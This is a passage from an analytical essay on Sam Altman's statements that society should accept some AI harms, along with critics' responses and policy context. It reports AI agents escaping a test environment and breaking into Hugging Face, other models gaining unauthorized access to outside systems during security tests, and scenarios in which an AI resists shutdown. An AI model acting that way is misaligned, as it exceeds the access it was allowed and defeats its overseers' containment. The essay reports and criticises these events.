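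Altman answers this objection with an exception. On the podcast he wanted careful safety testing for "extremely superhuman" models, and a year later he said the world should not accept catastrophic risks. The exception is reasonable, but it limits the argument from history to harms that society can survive and learn from. Somebody also has to distinguish those harms from catastrophic ones beforehand, and the history of cars is little help with that.

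AI may also move faster than the institutions that are supposed to contain it. Altman warned ABC News in 2023 that other developers would leave out OpenAI's safety limits and that society had "a limited amount of time" to work out how to react and what to regulate (Fortune, 2023). In *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out that Congress had still not passed a law on AI by October 2026, more than three years after Altman asked the Senate for oversight. The month before, Amodei had called for a global slowdown in AI development.

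In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that society's "built-in inertia" and skepticism of rapid change were probably "a good feature", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). If people adopt AI slowly, there is more time to build guardrails. But inertia also slows lawmakers, and criminals can use AI agents before the public accepts them.

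Altman's other reply is that developers can slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported that Altman backed Amodei's call on the day it appeared and promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. This is the better of the two replies, but it also concedes much of the objection, since developers wouldn't need to slow down if the guardrails were keeping up.

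### Altman's earlier warnings

Altman had warned about AI for years before the podcast, often about worse outcomes. In January 2023 he told the newsletter StrictlyVC that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In February 2024 he told a summit in Dubai that he worried less about killer robots than about "very subtle societal misalignments", which could do great damage without anyone intending it (Fortune, 2024). This concern resembles his later unease about billions of people talking to the same brain.

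In July 2025, less than three months before the podcast, Altman listed three "scary categories" at a Federal Reserve conference. In the first, a hostile actor gets superintelligence before others can defend themselves, and uses it to design a bioweapon or attack the power grid. The second is loss of control, where an AI system resists being switched off. In the third, AI takes over by accident, because people and governments come to rely on advice they no longer understand. The third category resembles the warning about "opaque algorithms" that Çıtak, who may have been thinking of this speech, wrongly placed in the podcast.

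By comparison, the podcast remark was vague and rather mild. But it was stronger in one respect, because Altman said in October 2025 that he expected bad things to happen, whereas "lights out" was a worst case and the three categories were possibilities.

### The year after the podcast

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had pursued a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it escaped the test environment and hacked the company, which had no part in the test.

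Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had simply cheated, which would make the breach an engineering failure rather than a rebellion.

OpenAI's models also hacked the Australian government, and Anthropic found four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps as a company", as quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

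In a 2 September interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said he suspected that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", which meant releasing models more slowly so that controls could catch up. He did not want people to read too much into the Hugging Face breach alone, but he thought caution was "extremely warranted" because progress was so fast and the models were becoming superhuman in many ways. He also said, "It has all gone quite well so far." About two weeks later, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved. At the end of the month, Tangermann reported, OpenAI paused development of its frontier models because the next one had shown too many signs of dangerous behavior.

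The comparison with earlier technologies fits deliberate misuse better than it fits breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Criminals hacked and defrauded people long before they had AI, so many of the guardrails already exist.

### The Politico interview

Politico published its interview with Altman on 4 October 2026, for the launch of a newsletter and podcast called *Decoded*. The interviewer asked how his view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's and Amodei's. "I think there's a lot of daylight," Altman answered, as quoted in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026). He said that, unlike "some of the stricter AI safety people", OpenAI believes the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. He added a second reason, "people having the agency", apparently meaning that people should be free to use AI and shape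 their own future with it.

Altman called OpenAI's position on regulation "lighter-touch" and admitted that harm would come with it. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Some bad things are going to happen as society figures out the resilience." Resilience has much the same role here as guardrails had on the a16z podcast. Both times, he expects society to develop these protections while the harm is already happening.

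Altman then said he would not severely restrict AI in return for a guarantee of no misuse, scams or major hacks, because he thought people would do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quoted him as saying that the world should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". His example of a catastrophic risk was a serious loss of control to AI.

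Altman said he understood people who think AI is so dangerous that a single lab in San Francisco should hold it and dole out the benefits. He considered this "a completely unacceptable trade-off", Wheatley reported. He saw shutting people out of AI's power and benefits as another way for things to go "horribly wrong". He had told Senra in August that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

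An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced systems, so the reference to a single lab describes its proposal poorly. Altman's own exception for superhuman models was similar, though it set a higher bar. In August, OpenAI had also backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control of a model, and asked the state to add monitoring during development.

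Amodei and OpenAI differ most plainly on who should have the final say over releasing a model. Amodei wants a regulator, modeled on the one for aviation, that could block a model or force a company to withdraw it. OpenAI had not gone that far. Days before the interview came out, its president, Greg Brockman, joined other AI executives at the White House in signing a voluntary agreement on safety standards. President Trump, who hosted them, had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Forster reported.

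### From expecting harm to accepting it

Altman's 2025 remark was a prediction. A person can expect bad things from AI and still want to stop all of them, as many of OpenAI's critics do. In 2026 he said what the world should do, which needs more argument to support.

Altman said that it would be impossible to prevent every bad use, that trying would mean denying most people access to the technology, and that the good would far exceed the bad. A weak form of this argument is hard to dispute, since every country with roads accepts some deaths that a speed limit of ten miles an hour would prevent.

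But Altman compared his position with a world of zero hacks and zero scams, whereas governments usually choose between more harm and less. Seat belt laws, for example, made driving safer without taking away anyone's car. Even if making AI perfectly safe would require too much restriction, it doesn't follow that a "lighter-touch" approach has the right amount. Altman also did not explain how he had arrived at "orders of magnitude". TechSpot made this complaint, arguing that AI's concrete benefits so far were harder to list than its harms and often small or experimental.

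His appeal to agency also fits some harms better than others. If anyone may use a powerful chatbot, some people will use it for fraud, and stopping them all might well mean restricting everybody. But the Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, so stricter containment would have taken nothing away from the public. That risk is also hard to call "bounded", since the agent had already broken out of the environment meant to contain it.

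### Reactions to the interview

The 2025 remark had drawn almost no named critics, but US Senator Bernie Sanders criticized the 2026 one within a day. On 5 October, he shared the clip and asked Altman which bad things people should accept, according to The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026). Sanders suggested tens of millions of lost jobs, mass surveillance, a mental health crisis among children, a financial crisis and mass extinction. "Let's not wait to find out," he wrote, and called for a pause on advanced AI. Extinction does not belong on the list, because Altman had explicitly ruled out catastrophic risks. The question is fair for the rest, because he had named hacks, scams and misuse but had not said whether mass unemployment would be acceptable.

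Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, said Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud". He paraphrased the message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful." Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) took its headline from another horrified response.

Marcus was pointing to a problem of consent. OpenAI profits from AI and its users choose to use it, but someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted scam may have done neither. Altman would presumably answer that restrictions also impose a choice on people, since they decide for everyone who may use AI. That is true, but it doesn't help the victim. Cars raised the same problem for pedestrians, and societies partly addressed it by making drivers liable for the harm they caused and, starting with Massachusetts in 1927, requiring them to carry insurance. In his widely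 quoted answers, Altman offers nothing comparable to people harmed by AI.

In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in The New Republic, Aronoff (2026) argued that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Much of the outrage fits her description. But Altman had also taken a position on regulation in the same interview, and Sanders responded to it by demanding a pause.
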